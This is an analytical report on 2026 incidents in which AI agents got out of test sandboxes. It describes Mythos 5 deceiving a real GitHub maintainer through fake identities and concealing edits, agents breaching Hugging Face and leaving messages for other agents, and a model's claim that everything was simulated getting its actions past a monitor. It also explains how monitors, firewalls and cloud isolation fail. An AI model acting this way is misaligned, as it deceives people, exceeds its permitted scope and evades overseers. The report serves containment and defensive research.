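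Training probably also made Mythos 5 worse than neighbouring models. Anthropic had prepared deliberately impossible tasks, in which it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, its safety scores were only slightly lower, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. It later trained a copy with a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model averaged 4.1.

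Anthropic also checked which of its product safeguards would have intervened if the three main incidents had happened in ordinary use. The classifiers that screen for hacking, which Anthropic leaves out of such tests, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Claude Code's automatic command screening was less consistent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

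### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, one established and one new. Seven models attempted a challenge on them, for 122 runs in total. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems, but AISI knowingly let them use the open internet to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have.

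AISI later found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope, in 10 runs between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no out-of-scope actions in a combined 44 runs.

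Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. To win approval, it created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some with harmful content, and tried to leave hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

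In this case a model deceived people over an extended period, whereas no agent in Anthropic's four incidents tried to conceal anything. AISI stresses that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI could not say for certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test, but it was deceiving the maintainer either way.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents did much the same through a shared mirror, which an operator can remove. But with open internet access, agents can use any public website that accepts posts instead, so separate virtual machines did not isolate AISI's runs from one another.

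No agent escaped its sandbox, and none tried to attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines protected AISI, as intended, but nothing in the design protected anyone else. AISI's other evaluations used detailed network controls to limit what agents could contact, but its hacking tests had kept the older, looser practice. AISI had once judged the risk acceptable, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

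Agents went out of scope partly because the tasks were difficult. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went out of scope. Giving agents a way to exit impossible tasks worked well in Anthropic's replays, but it would not have given those agents a reason to stop.

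AISI found no real-world harm from the models' actions, though a few had limited effects. It takes little comfort from this, because in several cases a person's caution was the only obstacle. The maintainer who refused the code, for example, might have accepted it on a busier day. AISI (2026) has since written that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and AISI no longer uses unrestricted internet access as its standard for hacking tests.

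Both organisations have published analyses of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that newer models more often notice they are being tested. The difference matters a great deal for containment because better training should carry over at least partly to real networks, whereas a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic's simulated exercises can't settle the question, since models may recognise those as tests too.

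### Why 1 in 23,500 and 1 in 12 don't compare

Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. These figures don't show that deliberate internet access, as in AISI's tests, is far more dangerous than accidental access, even though AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high.

The biggest difference is in which runs each organisation counts when calculating its rate. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many tests, some of which the models presumably solved without looking for a way out. It has not published how many of those runs involved Claude finding the open connection. AISI's 122 runs all used one hard challenge, and every agent had working access from the start. A fairer comparison would count only the Anthropic runs in which the agent was having trouble with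 its task and discovered that it was online. There might be few such runs, which would make the rate correspondingly high.

The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, while AISI looked for any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. A message to a stranger could count. Much of what AISI listed would probably not have counted in Anthropic's July review.

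The mix of models may also differ between AISI's runs and Anthropic's review. Mythos 5 accounts for more than a third of AISI's runs and nine of the ten bad ones. Without it, AISI's rate of bad runs drops to 1 in 79. Anthropic's review covered a range of models, and Mythos 5 may have contributed only a small share of its runs.

The ten runs are also not independent, so they provide less information than ten separate runs would. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same exercise and the same company, so a single coincidence of names produced most of Anthropic's count. At AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

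Anthropic's figure also depends on how well it searched. The first review missed the January run. The second search found it again, but covered so much unrelated material that its rate (7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million) is even less informative. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but didn't give the number of runs. AISI's figure is probably the most useful for an operator planning a test, because it describes one capable model on a hard task with an open connection, where 9 of 43 runs (about one in five) went wrong.

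### Telling a model it is offline and taking it offline

Anthropic's prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. A firewall rule would have blocked the connections whatever Claude believed, but this statement could only affect Claude's reasoning. Here the effect was harmful, because a model told that it is offline has some reason to think that a working website is simulated. Anthropic suggests that Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had disclosed the internet access.

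False information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Mythos 5 also went out of scope at AISI, where internet access was part of the design. AISI had not told its agents to avoid using the connection against outsiders or deceiving people. It had assumed that models with safety training did not need such instructions.

Clear instructions help, but their effect can fade quickly. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In replays of Mythos 5's run, researchers inserted a reminder, near the points where the model took harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. The real run lasted for almost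 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the top of the prompt would have been far back, although having it there from the beginning might have kept the model from starting to take harmful actions.

An operator can repeat reminders, and a monitor can add one when an agent strays. Both measures are reasonable, but they still depend on persuading the model. Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of its own correct judgement within a single action, and a model that can do this can presumably dismiss a reminder too.

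The environments differed in what actually stood between the agent and the internet.

| Test | What was supposed to keep the agent in | What was open or failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research environment | A network boundary, with software supplied through a package mirror | Flaws in the mirror |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | An offline environment, which existed only in the prompt | The agent's own container had a direct connection |
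| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Credentials inside the exercise gave access to the internet |
| Anthropic, research model and early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | The exercise's target machines were online, and the agent could connect through them |
| AISI, seven models | Virtual machines, to protect AISI's own systems only | Nothing failed; AISI had set no limits on outside destinations |

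Anthropic's incidents had at least three different openings, although one partner built all the environments. Checking the agent's own container would have revealed only the first. To find the others, a tester would have had to try the credentials in the exercise and test the connections of the machines the agent was supposed to attack. Those machines need particular attention in a hacking exercise because the agent's job is to take control of them, which gives it their network access.

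Anthropic and Irregular believed that a boundary existed, so they had little reason to look for a gap. Anthropic names careful validation of every internet path before a test as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents. In a basic check, the tester tries to reach an outside address they own from each machine in the exercise, including the targets, and does not start the test if any attempt gets a response.

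## How quickly are breaches noticed and stopped?

Even a careful check before a test can miss an opening, and the damage then depends largely on how quickly somebody notices. An agent can also keep looking for another way through a boundary that holds at first. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt package mirror refused three requests for outside addresses about 35 hours before agents reached the internet through it. An operator who notices such refusals can stop the run while the boundary still holds. Detection is therefore part of containment, since a monitored boundary has to hold only until someone can act, not for as long as the agent keeps trying.

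### What each kind of monitoring can miss

Network monitoring records which machines communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. It revealed two of the 2026 cases. At OpenAI, a tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. At AISI, staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Both signals stood out, but most of the agents' activity looked ordinary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged commands and results through ordinary public web services, and they communicated with one another through a mirror they were supposed to use. AISI's agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, its traffic would probably have looked like any other visit to GitHub.

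Host monitoring uses sensors on the machine itself to record events such as a program starting or gaining administrator rights. It can reveal a breakout that involves no outside connection. During a hacking test, though, a lot of normal activity looks like an attack, and an agent that takes over a machine may be able to switch off the sensors there. OpenAI is therefore also monitoring the accounts and management systems behind its research machines. Its July 19 alert came from this kind of data, which showed unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror.

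The remaining kind of monitoring covers the agent's transcript, meaning its tool calls, their results and its written reasoning. Another model usually reads the transcript. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning for some time, but had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research workloads.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but it can also mislead the monitor. Claude Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated led Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor to pass nearly all of its actions. By contrast, in a run of Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor found nothing to flag in the model's instructions, commands or results, and would probably have missed the run if the model had not written about the harm.

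A model's reasoning also helps a monitor only while the model writes it candidly. Before overhauling its training in April 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning itself in a fraction of runs. It tries hard to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning.

### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for intrusions. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Claude was running inside a virtual machine, which the software detects only as a single program, the hypervisor, with no view of the activity inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

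The virtual machine is still the better choice for a user who mainly fears damage to the laptop, but it can be a serious problem for a company whose compliance rules require it to monitor every computer. A sensor inside the virtual machine would restore monitoring, but an agent that took over the guest kernel could probably disable the sensor. The operator could instead record tool calls in the harness, outside the virtual machine. That record is harder for the agent to alter, but it covers what the agent asked for and may miss some of what its programs did afterwards. OpenAI probably faces the same problem now that it requires virtual machines for its riskier research workloads.

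Anthropic also argues that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight, and it offers a container setup in which Claude Code can run without approval for each action. This makes sense for approvals, which users mostly grant anyway, but it doesn't justify relaxing monitoring. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection and didn't need approval for each command, but somebody still had to notice when they got out.

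### From an hour to seven months

The table gives the delays in the publicly known cases from the operators' side.

| Case | Time until the first alarm | What raised it | Time from alarm to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, takeover of the mirror on June 26 | About a day | A port sweep | Eight days |
| OpenAI, breakout of July 8 | Eleven and a half days | Unusual account activity | Five and a half hours before responders began stopping runs |
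| Anthropic, run of January 2026 | About seven months | A search of old transcripts | The run had already ended |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | About three months | A search of old transcripts | The run had already ended |
| AISI, activity from July 25 | Three days | Traffic through Tor | Within an hour |

OpenAI's first delay happened because people did not act on what they already knew. According to its timeline, agents left the first file in the mirror on April 20, and by late May one team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access. After the port sweep alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

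It continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the mirror, causing an outage that set off a second alert. Agents that made fewer requests might have kept their access for longer. OpenAI says that even then, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

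After the breakout of July 8, the next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out and published an account of the attack. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on July 20, 23 days after the alert that had not stopped the June run.

The events of July 19 show how much can happen between an alert and a response. At 14:43, while OpenAI was still investigating, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. At 15:59, they took over one of the machines hosting the mirror. One agent solved its assigned hacking challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

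Cleanup took even longer. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

Hugging Face did better than OpenAI with less information. The agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security data, and it discovered the attack by connecting several signals that looked minor individually. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters, which are meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run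 on their own hardware, and finished in hours what they say would usually have taken days.

In Anthropic's cases, the evidence went unnoticed in stored transcripts until someone checked them. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI went public, and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The January run was not discovered until August.

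These discoveries came too late to limit what the agents did, but they allowed Anthropic to warn the affected organisations. The two it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing themselves. Only PyPI reacted quickly. Its automatic checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but this did not stop the agent.

AISI responded fastest of the three testers. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the first out-of-scope action had happened three days earlier. AISI admits that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

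### Eighty actions in half an hour

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing concerning activity. The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how much an agent, or a group of agents, can do in that time. Hugging Face's post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions. Extracts reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* date these actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Over those nearly 108 hours, the average was about 163 actions an hour, or about 80 in the 30 minutes that a notification could take.

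The figure would have been higher at the busiest times. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, shows a spike in activity on the third day, July 11. The true total is probably higher too, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover from logs. The 30 minutes also start when a monitor flags the activity, so the figure leaves out anything the agents do before that.

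Hugging Face says that most of these actions failed, and Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Eighty actions therefore usually include far fewer than eighty harmful ones. The failures still made the attack harder to detect, because defenders had to find the few successful steps among thousands of others. Simulated commands also don't break anything, so they don't cause the kind of outage that alerted OpenAI in July.

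At 04:38 UTC on July 11, one of Hugging Face's servers first disclosed its credentials to an agent. By 05:04 they were on the agents' message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. That took 26 minutes, less than the notification target. However, the agents did not run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, and they gained administrator access later that night. A notification half an hour after the leak would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but early enough to prevent most of the intrusion if OpenAI had then stopped the runs.

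OpenAI also gives staff who are paged about a severe alert 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI had applied this rule and treated the July 19 alert as severe, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents read the secrets.

A one-hour delay is short compared with an attack that lasts for days, but too long for irreversible acts, such as deleting a stranger's account or publishing malware that other computers install automatically. A monitor has to intervene before the agent takes such actions.

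### Blocking, paging and shutting down

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors the company's own hacking tests for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call from running, ends the task, and alerts a person.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments and modified it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Some of those environments were still on hold at the end of August, awaiting manual review or an updated version. Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards must now monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. Their monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and should alert a person and end the run if it goes beyond that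 scope.

OpenAI's approach depends more on people. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

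The rule that staff pause unless they can rule out a real problem probably matters more than the paging. On June 27, people investigated the alert, understood much of what was happening, and let the run continue. Paging the same people at night might not have changed their decision. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to stop a run.

It is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the whole company by workload type, agent type or task. Closing one sandbox would have done little in July, because each sandbox was short-lived and the agents rebuilt their tools in the next one. To end the attack, responders had to stop all runs of the same test. The later discovery of another version of the model suggests that even finding every copy was difficult.

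Other new measures should produce more warning signals. OpenAI is setting tripwires, decoys that trigger an alert when an agent touches them, and running automatic probes to check whether its controls still work. AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. The attack on Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

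### Would these measures have caught the incidents?

Anthropic says its new blocking classifiers reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. This is encouraging but not surprising, because Anthropic built the classifiers after those incidents to stop that kind of behaviour. A better test would be a kind of incident Anthropic had not seen when it built them.

The developers also cite safeguards that they can't use in a hacking test. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. But the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, when the model had read little more than its instructions, probably because those instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped a well-behaved run just as quickly. OpenAI likewise reports that its product safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym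 as high-risk, but that flag would apply to the test itself, whether or not an agent left its sandbox.

Claude Code's automatic screening, which denies individual actions and lets the agent continue, would have intervened effectively in two of the three incidents. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, which the screening also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. After three consecutive denials, Claude Code prompts the user for a decision, but nobody is there to answer during a test that runs unattended for a day. Ending the whole task at the first serious violation, as the new classifier does, seems safer for tests, although each false alarm then ends a run unnecessarily.

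OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means no later than early July 10. The agents got onto the internet just after midnight on July 8, so the page could have come before or after they got out. A warning also does not always stop a run, as the alert of June 27 shows. In separate preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

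The independent review of the Hugging Face attack did not test OpenAI's claims. Redwood Research explains that the company's planned fixes were outside the review's scope. Later in 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in this kind of monitoring.

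## How much does containment depend on cloud operators and other outside companies?

The sandboxes, firewalls and monitors described so far often run on computers that belong to another company. Leading AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, and the companies they rent it from may be renting too. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the world's three largest cloud operators, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

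The chain of companies that supply an AI developer's computing can be long. Hayden (2025), in *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads*, reports that Microsoft agreed to pay the neocloud Nebius $17.4 billion for computing capacity for its internal AI team. Most of that capacity was to come from a New Jersey data centre that Nebius had built with another company, DataOne. Under another agreement, the neocloud CoreWeave was to supply machines to OpenAI through Google's cloud, which puts two operators between OpenAI and the hardware. Even Nvidia, which designs the chips, signed a $1.5 billion contract to lease 18,000 of them back from the neocloud Lambda.

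The table shows who usually does what for a typical agent. One company often fills several of these roles.

| Company | What it controls | What it can see | What its failure could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Doors, power and cooling | Who enters, and how much power the machines use | Let an intruder touch the machines; an agent would gain little |
| Cloud operator | Machines, hypervisors, networks and the control plane | Traffic patterns, and the machines' memory unless it is encrypted | Let staff copy model weights, or let an agent reach other customers |
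| Provider of managed services, such as databases and stores for passwords | Data and permissions that customers keep there | Much of what customers store | Give an agent keys, or a route out |
| Software supplier | The code that sandboxes and their supporting services run | Usually nothing after installation | Open every sandbox that relies on the flawed program |
| Outside tester | The test's sandbox, tasks and network rules | The agent's actions and network traffic | Let an agent reach strangers, or leak the keys to an unreleased model |
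| AI developer | The weights, the harness, and who gets which model with which safeguards | What the model reads and writes | Leave an agent with more access than any other company expects |

Most of the 2026 failures came from the lower half of the table. Flaws in JFrog's software let OpenAI's agents escape through the package mirror, and an outside partner's misconfigured environments gave Anthropic's models internet access. None of the incidents is known to have involved a flaw in a cloud operator's isolation.

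### Getting in and getting out

When a developer rents machines from a cloud operator, someone who works for the operator or has broken into its systems could steal the model weights. Separately, an agent could escape through the operator's control plane or a neighbouring service.

Stopping the theft of model weights and stopping an agent from getting out call for different defences, partly because they involve different amounts of data. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 security experts, calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data, and it is hard to move unnoticed. A developer can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves its machines. Such a limit would hardly affect an agent trying to get out, since a command to an outside server or a stolen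 password takes up only a few bytes.

The July 19 breach at OpenAI shows how an agent can use a cloud operator's control plane without breaking the operator's security. The research cluster where agents became administrators ran on a managed service from OpenAI's cloud operator. According to OpenAI, agents there obtained access tokens for two more of the operator's services, one that stores secrets and one that manages permissions. They used these tokens to create the internet-facing load balancers. The control plane presumably worked as designed, because its instructions came with a customer's valid credentials.

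A cloud operator cannot easily prevent this. It might notice an odd pattern of requests, but customers' own software creates load balancers all the time. The customer can prevent it more easily by withholding permission to change network boundaries from any account that an agent might take over.

### Where the operator's responsibility ends

Cloud contracts divide responsibility for security between the operator and the customer. The operator is generally responsible for the building, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, and the customer for the programs it runs, who can log in and which connections it opens. The division depends on the service. A company that rents a bare machine has to secure nearly everything above the hardware, whereas one that uses a managed database leaves updates to the operator but still decides who may read the data.

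The application that OpenAI's agents took over in July, hosted on the cloud company Modal, fell on the customer's side of this division. A Modal customer had built it to run code from anyone on the internet and had put it online without requiring a login. Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The agents' code ran inside that customer's container, and no other customer's work was affected. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, gave the same account to Fortune (2026) and in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

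Modal has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI's report supports it. Both describe isolation that held while the attack went ahead. Modal's boundary protected Modal and its other customers, but the agents didn't need to cross it because they could use the customer's container as a relay to outside services. Later, with credentials stolen from Hugging Face, they also connected the container to Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass the protections on its code.

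Modal points out that it never leaves such an application open by default. It recommends that customers require a login, accept connections only from known addresses, treat submitted code as untrusted, and restrict outgoing traffic to what the application needs. Restricting outgoing traffic might have mattered most here, because a container that could not contact outside services would have been of little use as a relay. The application existed to run other people's code, and the agents had already found many leaked passwords elsewhere, so a login might only have delayed them.

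The agents used a second outside company, which OpenAI does not name, in a similar way. From July 9 to 13, they kept stolen credentials, attack programs and other data in a user's account at the company, which stores software for developers. Somebody had already leaked the account's credentials online, and OpenAI found no sign of harm to the company beyond that account. An attacker could use the company's systems, like Modal's, even when they worked correctly.

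### What dedicated hardware leaves shared

A developer can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting whole machines, an arrangement known as bare metal. The operator also does not put its own hypervisor underneath the developer's software. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI developers rent from neoclouds in this way and generally give the operator at most read-only access to their systems. Hayden says that companies with skilled AI teams also prefer bare metal because they want to run their own software.

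The machines still share networks, storage and management systems with other customers' machines. Nanos and colleagues examined these shared parts on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells industry data and rates cloud companies, so the firm benefits when security becomes a reason to consult its ratings. They used ordinary customer access, looked only for configuration mistakes and already public flaws, and told each provider what they found.

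In the worst case, one provider ran a single control plane for several customers, against the advice of the company that makes the software. Programs on the cluster were more than two years out of date, and the provider had not blocked traffic between customers. Using two customer accounts of its own, the team showed within an afternoon that one customer could run code in another's environment.

Another customer on the same cluster was a company that serves AI models to the public. An attacker in that position could read people's prompts and might also change the model's replies. An agent takes its commands from those replies, so one that runs without approvals would execute the attacker's commands on its user's computer. The cloud company's mistake could therefore harm users who might never have heard of the company.

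Elsewhere, the team found a monitoring system that displayed each customer's data separately but relied on a single key that could read every customer's data. The exposed customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. On another provider's internal network, the researchers could see the names of 532 machines and connections, including other customers'. A third cluster was so badly misconfigured that the team's own four machines could not communicate with one another, although the team could see 80 machines on the network.

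Several providers had also not fixed a container flaw that Nvidia had patched in 2025. The researchers escaped from their containers, gained administrator access to the virtual machine outside, and stopped there. They conclude that providers who put every container inside a virtual machine are much safer than those who rely on containers alone. This agrees with the British advice on hypervisors.

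All of these findings describe what a hostile customer could do, and an agent that takes over its developer's rented machine is in the same position. Bare metal strengthens that position in one respect. Many AI servers contain a network card with its own small computer, which providers often use to enforce the firewall and keep customers apart. By default, Nvidia's version of this card trusts the server's administrator, who on bare metal is the customer. The researchers found at least one server where the customer could reach the card. Changes to the card's software also survive when the provider wipes the server for the next customer.

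The article describes striking cases but rarely gives the number of providers, out of 25, that had a given fault, so it does not establish the "most" in its title. SemiAnalysis also warned the customers and investors of providers that were slow to respond, which is unusual pressure from a firm that rates them. The individual findings are still credible because providers either confirmed the fixes in writing or let the team verify them. The team also published results that disappointed it, having expected AI to cause a surge in reported software flaws and mostly found no clear change. Large operators did better but not perfectly. One of Microsoft's environments passed the container software checks but had an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum.

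### Encrypted memory and remote attestation

Dedicated hardware does not protect against the cloud operator's own staff, who still have physical access to the machine. Encrypting the disks helps only in part, because the processor has to decrypt the model's weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment could read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so even the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read its contents. The developer can check this setup through remote attestation. The chip measures the software loaded into the protected area and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the measurement matches the expected one.

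The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it has flaws. Vendors generally don't promise that their products will withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a data centre's own staff would have. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, security also depends on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, so a weakness there could expose the AI chip too. An attacker might also extract data by combining operations that are individually permitted.

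Confidential computing protects only against someone getting in. An agent inside a protected area can still contact every destination that the network rules allow. Encryption may even make the agent harder to supervise, because the operator can no longer inspect the memory of a machine that behaves suspiciously. Companies that used Claude Cowork had the same difficulty when its virtual machine hid the agent from their security software.

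### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments

In November 2025, users of LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, argued about how much security a developer can promise on other companies' computers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had set a security standard called ASL-3 for some of its models. Under this standard, Anthropic promised strong protection of the model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and "corporate espionage teams". The promise excluded sophisticated insiders, whom the policy defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

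*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that Anthropic could not keep this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their own clouds, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a corporate espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Since the policy names corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for cloud companies, Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating it.

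Habryka, who runs the forum, objected mainly that the practice did not match the text, and did not consider the arrangement especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deploys its models and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then wrote that a May 2025 amendment addressed the concern. Anthropic's record of changes confirms that the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

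They then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the word covers people at partner companies who have authorised access, which put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. For models of that generation, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way, and that the definition would include thousands of people.

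Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. This helped Habryka's case, because most data centre staff have no authority to use the weights. Under Karnofsky's reading, the exclusion would not apply to these staff, so the policy would still promise protection against them.

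Others disputed the technical premise. One participant argued that in a well-built cloud, access to a server does not give access to customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, gives no employee a way to read what customers are processing, and an outside security firm that reviewed the design found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of success. He cited one of Anthropic's own papers on what data centres would need to resist them.

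Habryka had the stronger case on the wording, because few readers would expect one company's "insiders" to include another company's executives. It remains unclear whether anyone could extract the weights, because neither side published a test and outsiders cannot check Clinton's assurance. Karnofsky's view of the motive is plausible, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would probably lose many other customers.

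Another objection in the discussion matters more for containment. Criminals commonly break in by taking over an insider's account, so a security standard that does not cover what insiders can do may also give weak protection against outsiders who do this. It may give weak protection against agents too, since in July 2026 they relied heavily on other people's credentials.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer language in the next version. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, which it said was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around recommendations for the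 whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The dispute was therefore about an older version of the policy, but Anthropic's models still run on its partners' machines.

### Security levels for model weights

One participant in the dispute searched a 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute, to see how it used the word "insider". The report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced five security levels that are still the common vocabulary for this subject. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

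- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional attackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders such as employees.
- Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the most capable state institutions.
- Level 5 should stop the operations to which those institutions give top priority.

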